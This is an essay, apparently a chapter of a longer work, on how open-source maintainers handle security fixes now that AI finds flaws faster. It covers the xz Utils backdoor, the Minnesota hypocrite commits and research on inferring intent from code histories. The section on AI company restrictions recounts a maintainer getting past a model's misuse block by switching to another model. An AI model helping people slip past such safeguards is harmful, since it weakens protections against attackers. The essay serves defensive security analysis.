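Embargoes are hard work for volunteers. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, explains that developers can't put a secret fix in the public repository, so they lose the automatic tests that run there. They also can't ask the wider community to review or test the fix, and they have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because someone forgets one of the many steps.

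Madhavapeddy published the cohttp fix early so that more people would review it. The release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, names three outside reviewers. It also describes a new function for programs that use a page's address to decide who may see it, so the work went beyond the reported flaw. A private invitation might have reached the same three reviewers, in which case early publication gained little.

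Extra time before publication can help developers avoid releasing a partial fix. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-01* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the language itself. The developers finished their "final patch" on 24 December 2025, but a month later fuzzing found further related issues. They published the fixed versions and the advisory together in February. Releasing the December patch immediately would probably have given attackers a clue to the remaining problems.

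An embargo can also include people outside the project. In May 2026, developers fixing a library for tar archives told two other software teams about the flaw two days before the release, according to OCaml's *OSEC-2026-08* (2026).

However, an embargo helps only if attackers don't find the flaw independently, and AI has made it more likely that they will. Preparations for a fix can also reveal the flaw. PentesterLab (2026) compares maintainers to the Allied codebreakers of the Second World War, who sometimes left intelligence unused so that the Germans wouldn't realise their code was broken. An unexpected release or a burst of work on one component could similarly alert an attacker.

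The developers of curl, a program and library for transferring data, accepted a small risk of this kind in October 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced a week in advance that the next version would fix a high-severity flaw, but withheld all details until the release (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The notice gave users time to prepare for the update and gave attackers very little information about where to look.

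### Vague messages and missing tests

A project can also publish a fix without revealing that it concerns security. It can describe the fix as an ordinary improvement, as Mozilla does, or hold back the accompanying test. Neither measure was a strong defence in the Firefox experiments, where Mythos Preview succeeded without the tests and GLM 5.3 succeeded without informative commit messages.

Researchers were training programs to detect unannounced security fixes years before these models existed. VulFixMiner, a system from 2021, classified commits by their code changes, without using the commit messages. It was meant to help users learn about a fix before the official advisory so they could update sooner, but attackers can use the same ability to start work on an attack sooner.

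A vague message also causes maintainers lasting problems. Suppose the developer of the booking program had labelled the May commit "Tidy date parsing". An attacker could still see the new check for empty text and try a blank date on an old copy. But a maintainer who ran blame on that line three years later would find no explanation for the check and might remove it as clutter. Something like this may have happened in WebKit, whose developers reintroduced a fixed flaw while reorganising the code.

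AI models that maintainers use lose the same information. KNighter inferred the rule about `devm_kzalloc` easily because the commit message explained the danger. The models that sorted commits by purpose did as well with the message alone as with the diff, so they would probably label a security fix as housekeeping if its message described tidying. A search for unfixed flaws similar to past ones could then skip that commit, and people who copy important fixes into older versions could overlook it too.

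Developers on other projects also learn from clear records. *Security issues to look out for in OCaml* advises developers to study security bugs fixed in other programming languages, because the OCaml version probably has the same flaw. Someone who read the Julia advisory in June and checked how OCaml's web libraries handled file requests might have found the cohttp flaw two months earlier.

Maintainers can reduce the harm from withholding the explanation by publishing it once users have had time to update. This is slightly awkward in Git, because rewriting a commit's message changes its identifier and those of all later commits. Git can attach a note to an old commit without changing it, but other people's copies of the project don't receive these notes by default. A simpler method is to add the withheld test in a later commit, with a message that explains the flaw and identifies the original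 fix. Running git blame on the fixed line will still lead to the vague message first, so a model or person that stops there will miss the explanation.

### Releasing faster

Maintainers have less reason to disguise a fix if it reaches users soon after it becomes public. Google has released weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, and Mozilla released new versions of Firefox about once a week in the autumn of 2026. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's experiment had waited a median of 19 days for a release, so a weekly schedule shortens the wait considerably, but it still left enough time for Epoch AI's attacks.

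Browsers also have the advantage of updating themselves. Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers don't control the computers that run their software. After the cohttp release, someone had to update each program that used the library. In late August, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the package as vulnerable in every version of Debian it covered. Releasing the fix a few days earlier would have done little for people who waited for Debian to supply it.

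Faster releases also mean more work and less time for testing. For its October release, the curl project shortened its usual eight-week cycle to six weeks and published 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg also prepared updates for three older versions, which took 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. A rushed fix is more likely to be incomplete, and maintainers then have to repair it publicly in the next release.

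According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Madhavapeddy proposes combining several measures, including private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching". In virtual patching, a service in front of a website blocks requests that try to use the flaw until the site's owner installs the real fix. This could help with a web library like cohttp, but it wouldn't protect programs that people run on their own computers.

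### Handling minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private. In September 2025, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project received three or four security reports a week and handled them all privately at first. By late October 2026, about ten were arriving each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

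In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls the change part of a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers. More than 90% of submissions in the last few years could quickly be rated below high severity, so the policy removes most of the secret work. Outsiders can now help judge a report, write the advisory and work out when the flaw entered the code. AI agents are fairly good at that last task when given a fix. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that maintainers label each report as it moves through the process, and anyone can object to their conclusion.

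The obvious drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before a fix exists. The policy also depends on an early judgement of severity. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the person reporting a flaw post it directly on the public tracker if they consider it less than high severity, and they may be wrong. Attackers can also combine two minor flaws into a serious one, much as GLM 5.3 combined two flaws to reach a Firefox user's files.

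Bressers supports the policy and wants other projects to adopt something similar, but admits that the expected benefits are speculation. He concedes that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers, but thinks it matters more whether openness helps the developers. The policy has been in use for only a few weeks, so it is too early to say how much attackers will gain from it.

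For most projects, curl's division by severity seems more sensible than a single rule for all flaws. Secrecy is worth the effort when a flaw could do serious damage and a release can follow quickly. For a minor flaw, a few days' protection probably doesn't justify the maintainers' time. In either case, maintainers can publish the full explanation and the test once a fixed version is available.

### What AI companies restrict

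AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting access to their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix the most urgent problems first. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* names the UK government, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Oracle among those that praised the project. But Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, called the publicity around the model's release an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" after it had found one vulnerability in curl.

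Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, because models perform best on code that resembles their training data. That choice leaves out medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks, where Mythos would probably be worst at finding flaws without expert help. The head start was also short, because the openly downloadable GLM 5.3 appeared about four months after Glasswing began.

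Companies also train or monitor their public models to block suspected misuse. In the cohttp case, the block stopped a maintainer from examining his own library because he wasn't part of Glasswing, so he switched to another model. An attacker could have done the same. The case shows that defenders need a quick way to prove who they are, though one refusal doesn't show how many attackers such blocks deter.

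Anthropic's OSS-Scanner avoids the problem by running the model on the company's own machines and sending the findings to projects that sign up. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first batch curl received, on 5 November. It contained 23 ordinary bugs and 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. Many reports included a suggested patch. Stenberg thought that other people with capable models would probably have reported the same flaws anyway, but the curl team still had to check all 45.

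### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Mozilla argues that defenders benefit when flaws become easier to find. When finding one flaw took an expert months, defenders didn't have time to find them all, while an attacker needed only one. If models make every flaw easy to find, defenders can work through the flaws in a program until few remain. PentesterLab also argued in early 2026 that defenders had the advantage, because AI helps maintainers write and deploy fixes quickly, and steady improvements can break an attack that depends on several flaws.

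This argument depends on people fixing the vulnerabilities the models find. Bressers observes that finding vulnerabilities now takes very little effort, while fixing them still takes a lot. Curl's backlog began to refill as soon as the October release came out. Ten days later, Stenberg had spent most of the week sorting reports and fixing bugs, and he still had thirteen newly confirmed vulnerabilities left. These were apparently minor, since the project planned to handle them in public.

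Even serious flaws in major software can remain unpatched for weeks after they are reported. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of the PHP case from the security company Wiz, whose researchers found the first of the flaws with the help of AI models. Within two days, Wiz had confirmed that an outsider could use it to run commands on websites built with Drupal or WordPress. Wiz reported the flaw to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the report four weeks later and released patched versions on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

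Models can find flaws and write patches, but many of the patches are incomplete, so a maintainer still has to review them. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of Rclone, a program for copying files, as saying that it received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. About three-quarters of the reports contained something worth examining, so the maintainer couldn't safely ignore them.

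Mozilla's argument is therefore most convincing for Mozilla and similar organisations, which have paid staff and can update their users' software automatically. A volunteer project has neither advantage, and in the meantime attackers can find its flaws just as cheaply. Clearing these backlogs would also put anyone who updates late at risk, because each public fix adds a diff from which attackers can work out how to break into unpatched systems.

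## Histories written to deceive: xz Utils and the University of Minnesota commits

Maintainers sometimes describe a security fix vaguely so that attackers won't notice it. An attacker who contributes to a project also hides the purpose of a change, and may surround it with years of honest-looking work. The history used to infer intent is then deliberately misleading, as it was in xz Utils between 2021 and 2024 and, on a smaller scale, in the Linux kernel in 2020.

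### The xz Utils attack

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More followed, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes these early patches as apparently fine even in retrospect.

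In the spring of 2022, strangers began emailing the project to complain about slow progress and urge Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that health problems had limited his work and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The strangers' addresses don't seem to appear anywhere else online, so the attacker probably invented these people. Jia Tan could commit changes directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

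Jia Tan did a lot of real work on xz Utils. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found that the attacker was active for 2.6 years, reviewed other people's code competently and contributed more documentation and translation than code. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) attributes 17.4% of the project's 2,854 commits to Jia Tan, or about 500, so fewer than 2% of Jia Tan's commits were malicious.

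A model could have correctly inferred the immediate purpose of almost any of the other commits, because a patch that fixed a bug really was meant to fix that bug. The deception was about the wider goal of gaining enough authority to publish a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

Some commit messages were false too. In March 2024, Jia Tan replaced two files and explained that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. The real reason was to stop error reports that might have exposed the backdoor. Maintainers commonly want reproducibility, and models accepted less natural explanations when Zhang and colleagues gave them falsified messages.

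It is still unclear whether some of the changes were part of the attack. In 2023, a little-known contributor submitted a performance improvement that later helped the attacker, and Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether it was genuine. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how, in November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one. The maintainers accepted the change without noticing anything suspicious. It may have been an early attempt at sabotage or just careless programming.

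The backdoor came out in a February 2024 release. About a month later, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The logins were also taking longer, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). Freund at first suspected an ordinary performance problem and found the backdoor while looking for the cause. The backdoor had reached only test versions of the major Linux distributions.

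Freund then considered whether Jia Tan was responsible or someone had taken over Jia Tan's computer. He thought a takeover was less likely because the activity had lasted several weeks and Jia Tan had publicly discussed the supposed fixes. His judgement therefore depended partly on messages outside the repository.

Collin later reviewed almost three years of commits. The project also reverted some changes that nobody had shown to be malicious, because they made the code harder to maintain. Anyone who counts every revert after an attack as sabotage will therefore overcount.

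### The University of Minnesota commits

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel under false names to see whether reviewers would catch them. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits". The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, reconstructed the events in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021).

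The study involved four patches. Kernel developers rejected three and accepted the fourth, which turned out to be correct. Its author had meant to write a bad change but had misunderstood the code, so a reviewer who correctly inferred the author's intent would have rejected a sound patch.

During review, the researchers looked like honest beginners. One reviewer took time to teach the sender how to correct a patch the sender already knew was bad. In another case, the sender apologised for the mistake. The group also accidentally sent a genuine fix under one of the false names, "James Bond". By the time the maintainer reached it, the developers knew the name was false and ignored the patch.

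The same group had contributed roughly 400 ordinary bug fixes since 2018. In April 2021, after seven months of silence, one of its members sent several more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, concluded that the experiment had resumed. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that he told other maintainers to reject submissions from the university by default, proposed reverting 190 of its past commits, and set aside 68 more for manual review. The sender said the new patches came from an unreliable bug-finding program, but Kroah-Hartman didn't believe it.

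The sender was apparently telling the truth. The board and other kernel developers examined 435 past commits:

| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
| No longer relevant because the kernel had dropped the code | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |

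80% of the commits were correct and about 15% were faulty. In Lu's reply for the university, the researchers confirmed the findings and said that the four patches from August 2020 were the only ones of their kind. They said the April patches were poor but sent in good faith. By that account, the 65 or so faulty commits were honest mistakes. The university had an obvious interest in saying this, but the board found no other planted flaws in its review.

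The review found an error rate of 15%, which contradicts Kroah-Hartman's claim that the group's submissions were "almost universally wrong". He had taken as proof the fact that other developers had already reverted or corrected some of the commits. Nobody reviewed a comparable group's commits in the same way, so it isn't clear that 15% is high for patches of this kind.

The suspicion also affected the written record, as messages on the proposed reverts said that developers had found the university's commits to be in "bad faith". In an exchange that Machek (2021) posted to the kernel mailing list, Kees Cook of the advisory board agreed that the wording should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes. A model that later relied on one of these messages would learn the wrong intent, even though the message's author was trying to be truthful.

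### How little one flawed commit proves

An honest mistake and a planted flaw can produce the same diff. Suppose the developer who wrote the booking program's March commit had secretly wanted to drive customers away. The ten-character check would have helped by rejecting dates like "2024-3-9", and the message "Fix crash on blank date" would still have been true. This is one form of the general problem of separating people's goals from their mistakes.

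The Minnesota figures allow a rough calculation of how much a flaw should raise suspicion. By Bayes' rule,

odds of malice after finding a flaw = odds before × P(flaw | malicious author) / P(flaw | honest author).

The review suggests that an honest author's commit has about a 0.15 probability of being flawed. Even if every commit from a malicious author were flawed, finding a flaw in a randomly chosen commit would multiply the odds of malice by only 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If one contributor in 1,000 were malicious, the probability of malice would rise from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The evidence is weaker still when attackers do mostly useful work. In xz Utils, a random commit from the attacker was much less likely to be malicious than a random Minnesota commit was to be wrong.

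Some changes are far more revealing. Honest developers almost never add a secret password that gives a stranger control of a computer, so finding one is strong evidence that somebody acted maliciously. The password may not identify the culprit, since an attacker can use a stolen account.

The author's motive often makes little difference to repairing the code. The board set out to remove flawed patches regardless of intent. PengZheng (2021), in a comment on *An update on the UMN affair*, objects that deliberate flaws may be much harder to find. Intent therefore matters in deciding how thoroughly maintainers should search the rest of an author's work. Such searches take a lot of work. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who helped with the Minnesota review.

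### Searching for suspicious contributors

Nealon tested whether public contribution records from xz Utils and 19 related projects could have singled out Jia Tan. Nealon ran one search for fairly new contributors who had merged their own changes without anyone else's review, and another for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being active for less than 20% of its history. After Nealon excluded people who had started more than four years earlier, each search returned Jia Tan and three other contributors.

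None of the others appeared to be an attacker. One, whom both searches flagged, had taken over a project after meeting its former maintainer in person. Others were established maintainers or worked for well-known technology companies. Nealon had to look beyond the commit data to learn most of this, and warns investigators not to presume malice.

A list of four names is short enough to check by hand, so searches like these could be useful. But Nealon designed the searches around Jia Tan's known behaviour and adjusted the limits after seeing the first results, so they were almost guaranteed to find Jia Tan again. The experiment doesn't show that they would catch a different attacker.

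A machine-learning system published by Ganz and colleagues in 2023 looked for unusual developer activity in Git histories. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that it detected 15 of 19 attacks (79%), with a false-alarm rate of 10.75%. Przymus and Durieux's xz dataset contains 1,020 commits, eight of them malicious. If the same rates applied to each commit, the system would flag about six of the malicious commits and 109 harmless ones.

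Kokkonis and colleagues' own system, Lily, runs the program instead of judging the author. It fuzzes the changed version and raises an alarm if the program does something unusual for it that the previous version didn't do. Lily caught backdoored commits in 90% of runs and raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits. It also checks complete releases, where it detected 83% of backdoors with 4.3% false alarms. Checking releases matters because attackers have sometimes tampered with only the release package, which reading commits would not have revealed.

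These results are much better than those of the history-based system, but the two sets of attacks shared only one project. Ten of Lily's 13 backdoors were also artificial, and the tests did not include xz Utils. Lily looks for hidden functions, so the figures don't show how well it would find a planted bug that resembles an ordinary mistake, as the Minnesota patches did.

### What language models have been tested on

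Language models can recognise much openly malicious code. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a system that found 564 previously unknown malicious repositories for $338. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), 13 models examined 4,070 packages, 370 of them malicious. The models caught most of the malicious packages but frequently flagged safe ones, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Both studies used models to look for harmful code, and neither examined whether a contributor with a long record of useful work had a hidden goal.

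A false description can also mislead a model that reviews code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that describing flawed code as safe made most of the models tested less likely to detect the flaw. This complicates intent inference, because the description is usually the best evidence of what an honest author meant. A maintainer could have a model assess the code before it sees the description, then check whether the assessment matches the description.

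No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given language models a contributor's full history and measured how well they separate attackers from honest contributors. A useful test would need plenty of honest contributors who made serious mistakes, because a model could otherwise score well by treating every bad patch as an attack. On the Minnesota commits, that approach would have produced about 65 false accusations. The test would also need obscure or private cases, since any current model's training data probably includes accounts of Jia Tan.

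Even a good model might not have enough information. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) agreed that malicious commits are hard to detect and stressed that analysing commits alone isn't enough. They also noted that a contributor without a reputation may simply be new. For xz Utils, a model would have needed the mailing list to see the pressure on Collin, and even then it could easily have mistaken the emails for complaints from impatient users.

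A model would therefore be more useful for flagging contributions for people to re-examine than for deciding who is malicious. False suspicion also does harm. After the Minnesota affair, the kernel developer Guenter Roeck wrote of being "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes" from strangers, and small fixes are how many honest contributors start.

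## From authors of code to human goals in general

A model that can infer developers' goals from a project's history might also be good at inferring what people want in other settings. AI safety researchers have studied this broader problem for years, because a system that acts for people has to account for what they would object to, and people rarely list all their objections.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

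Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and looks for the reward that best explains them.

People don't always choose the best action, so a common version of the method assumes that they choose well on the whole, with random slips. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there. The method assumes that the person chooses a with probability

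P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum covers every action b that the person could have taken. In words, people are more likely to take an action the better it serves their goals compared with the alternatives. If two actions serve those goals about equally well, the choice between them is close to random. The system tries out different rewards, each of which gives different values of Q, and keeps the one that makes the observed actions most probable.

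In May, the developer of the booking program could have restored the ten-character check or written a narrower one. If short dates matter to the developer, the narrower check might be worth two units more, and the formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%, that the developer would choose it. If short dates don't matter, the probability is 50%. The developer wrote the narrower check, which raises the odds that short dates matter by a factor of about 1.8. This is modest evidence, but further commits could add to it.

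### What an intact vase reveals

A system can also learn from how people have left things, without seeing them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room, and she would probably have knocked the vase over by now if she didn't care about it. Since the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she took care to avoid it. The robot learns little from the carpet, which would look the same whether or not she had walked on it.

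Their algorithm adapts inverse reinforcement learning to this single snapshot. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the weights. For each candidate θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts τ that could have led to the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ).

It then looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, taking into account which weights seemed likely beforehand.

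Shah and colleagues tested this in five small simulated worlds, where the robot's instructions left out something Alice cared about. In one, the robot had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some trees and inferred that it should pick more. In another, a battery was missing and a toy train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and gave it the other battery. A simpler robot that tried to change as little as possible did neither reliably. In a room with a moving train, it broke the train to keep it in place.

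The algorithm failed in a room where the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice would never have come near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then considered routes on which she would have had to step around the vase, and correctly concluded that she cared about it, even though she hadn't taken those routes.

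In these toy examples, the robot had an exact model of how its world worked, and the researchers chose the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to more complicated simulations by learning to work backwards from the present state to the past. In the paper's example of what a snapshot can't reveal, Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot can't tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be. Similarly, a check may be missing from a program because the developer didn't want it or because they didn't have time to add it.

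### What a history adds to a snapshot

A version history preserves many of the steps that Shah's robot has to infer. A model that saw only the booking program's code in May would have to consider pasts in which nobody thought of a ten-character check. The history shows that the developer tried one and withdrew it, which is much better evidence that short dates matter.

Commit dates help too. Shah and colleagues found that the robot's conclusions depended on how long it thought Alice had been active. If she has been in the room for a long time, an intact vase is stronger evidence of care, but two apples in a basket are weaker evidence of interest in apples, because she could have picked many more. A model reading a repository doesn't have to guess how much time has passed, and it can also check whether anyone worked near a line that has survived for ten years. If nobody did, the line's survival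 is little evidence that anyone wanted to keep it.

*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the steps help. The researchers wanted coding agents to learn the unwritten preferences of a project's developers. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, attempts an old change without seeing the developers' version. It then compares the two and writes down what it learned, such as which existing functions the developers prefer to reuse. After the agent had done 24 such exercises on a company's internal code, the researchers gave it seven later tasks.

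In the best of four set-ups, the overlap between the files the agent changed and the files the developers had changed rose from 61% to 80%. Two AI judges preferred its patches to those of an agent without the lessons in 55% and 58% of comparisons. In the worst set-up, they preferred them in only 26% and 46%. These results are only suggestive because they come from seven tasks in one project. The lessons seem to have helped mainly with where to make a change and what to reuse. In the one set-up with detailed scores, the judges more often favored the coding style of the agent without the lessons, and style is perhaps the most obvious example of a preference.

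### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour leaves a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. One is the reward R, which represents what the person wants. The other is the planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and blunders. Together they produce the person's behaviour π:

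p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, so the observer can't rule out any goal without assuming something about the planner. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The May commit in the booking program shows how this works. It handles a blank date, but "tomorrow" still crashes the program. At least four explanations fit:

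| What the developer wanted | How the developer pursued it |
|---|---|
| No crash on any text that isn't a date | Competently, but overlooked text such as "tomorrow" |
| No crash on a blank date, and an error for anything else malformed | Without mistakes |
| Nothing in particular | Would have written this code whatever the goal |
| As many crashes as possible | By doing the opposite of what would achieve this, with the same oversight as in the first row |

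The last two are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Any such program has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. "This person wants nothing and simply behaves like this" and "this person wants to do exactly what they do" each add almost nothing to that description, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation in the last row is about as simple as the one in the first, because it only reverses the goal and the planning.

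A realistic account of human error needs much more detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such facts. Examples like this one support the claim that realistic accounts are more complex, but the claim is still a conjecture. The results about the absurd explanations are proofs that assume a reasonable programming language for measuring length.

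A model that relied on simplicity alone would have no reason to classify a partial fix as a mistake, because it could always infer that the author wanted only that much. That may be true of the May commit, but it is hard to believe of the 2005 Linux fix with the spelling error. Readers recognise the error because they assume that programmers don't do useless work on purpose, a sensible assumption that doesn't come from the diff.

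### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a small set that would let a system infer the rest.

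Assumptions about a developer's competence can greatly change what a maintainer infers about intent. Suppose a maintainer initially thinks it equally likely that the booking developer wanted full protection or wanted to handle only blank dates. A developer who wanted to handle only blank dates would write the May check 90% of the time. If a careful developer who wanted full protection would overlook "tomorrow" 10% of the time, the commit lowers the probability that the booking developer wanted full protection to 10%. If a hurried beginner with the same goal would overlook it 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 40%. Because the commit is identical in both cases, evidence about competence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how often the developer's earlier fixes needed correction.

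People may also be unable to choose the option that would serve them best. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) studies robots that learn from people with limited abilities. In one simulation, a person steers towards a goal while trying to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance ahead. A robot that assumes the person could have taken any route might conclude that they don't mind being close to lava. A developer who fixes one driver without knowing that another has the same flaw is in a similar position.

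What people say can narrow the choice much further. A comment such as "customers can type anything here" would persuade most readers that the May commit was a partial fix. Strictly speaking, writing a comment is also behaviour, so the proof applies to it too. The reader has to assume that the author meant the comment, which is usually safe but would have been a mistake with some of Jia Tan's messages in xz Utils.

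Seeing someone's reasoning can help in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She might bet because her cards will probably win, or because Bob seems confident and she wants to flatter him by losing. The bet is the same in both cases, but seeing her calculation would reveal whether she was assessing the cards or Bob's manner. Discussions in bug reports sometimes provide this kind of evidence about developers.

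Language models probably pick up many of these assumptions from their training data, which is full of people explaining and criticising one another's behaviour. They would then also pick up people's disagreements. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

### A coding agent that models its user

Some coding agents now try to infer what their users want from earlier conversations. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel. The second agent keeps records of past sessions, a summary of the user's aims and preferences in each one, and an overall profile of the user. If the user asks for a program that collects data from websites, the coding agent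 can ask the second agent which software library the user is likely to prefer.

For their main test, the researchers built 15 user profiles from 453 sessions between developers and coding agents. They took 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, replaced the bug reports with vague requests, and had GPT-5 play the users. With Claude Sonnet 4, the paired agents solved 59.7% of the tasks, while the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) In an older test with vague requests but no past sessions, the paired agents solved 63.4% and the coding agent alone solved 51.9%.

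The large gap in the main test may be due more to communication than to knowing what users prefer. The score depended on the projects' own tests, which check whether a bug is gone, not whether the user likes the solution. The agents mainly lacked the bug report, which the simulated user had. Some of these users would answer only one question at a time, or refused to answer an agent that asked too many. An agent could learn from past sessions how to question such a user, which is a useful but narrow form of understanding.

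The records were much less useful without the second agent's interpretation. A coding agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 14.4% of the tasks when it searched the past sessions by itself, compared with 18.7% when it didn't have them. The simulated users also rated the agents from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4, the average rating rose from 2.57 to 3.62 when the second agent took part, but high ratings for failed tasks also became more common (21.5% against 8.8%). Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and found that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, with no sign that the agent had misled them about the outcome.

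Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions about what they wanted. The developers accepted 74.1% as they were and another 12.1% with changes. This is encouraging because they were judging suggestions about their own wishes. However, the study had no control group, and some of the suggestions would suit almost anyone, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small. Showing developers some suggestions based on another person's profile would reveal how much the personal history contributed.

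### Working out what users leave unsaid

Several tests from 2026 examine whether AI models act on wishes that users don't state. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes 205 everyday scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, but presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup. The agent can discover such constraints by exploring its environment before it acts. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. This isn't a general success rate, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. Newer models might also do much better.

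*EComAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well shopping agents find products for simulated customers, offers clearer evidence that unstated wishes are difficult in themselves. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% when a request had at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% when it had three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect, so the extra work alone can't explain the drop. Models that questioned the customer almost immediately did no better on implicit requirements than those that searched first.

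Coding agents can sometimes infer a lot from a vague request and the existing code. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a plan before the simulated user had revealed the details. Some models' plans covered more than 80% of the user's goals. On a task about importing authors into a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. The AI grader was probably more generous with plans than with code. The task also came from a public benchmark, so GPT-5.5 may have remembered some of the solution.

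None of these tests relies on a version history. *π-Bench* (2026) comes closer because its tasks include unstated user wishes, which a personal assistant can infer from earlier sessions or files in the user's workspace, or learn by asking. It records whether the assistant worked out each wish or the user had to supply it. Scoring this separately from task completion is useful because an assistant that always asks could complete every task without inferring anything.

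### Knowing a goal and achieving it

An agent can know what a user wants and still fail to deliver it. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user reveals requirements gradually, inspects the work and asks for corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the 75 tasks when given full instructions at the start, but 26.7% when working with this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Yet by the end of the conversation, both models' code appeared to address more than 90% of the user's goals on average.

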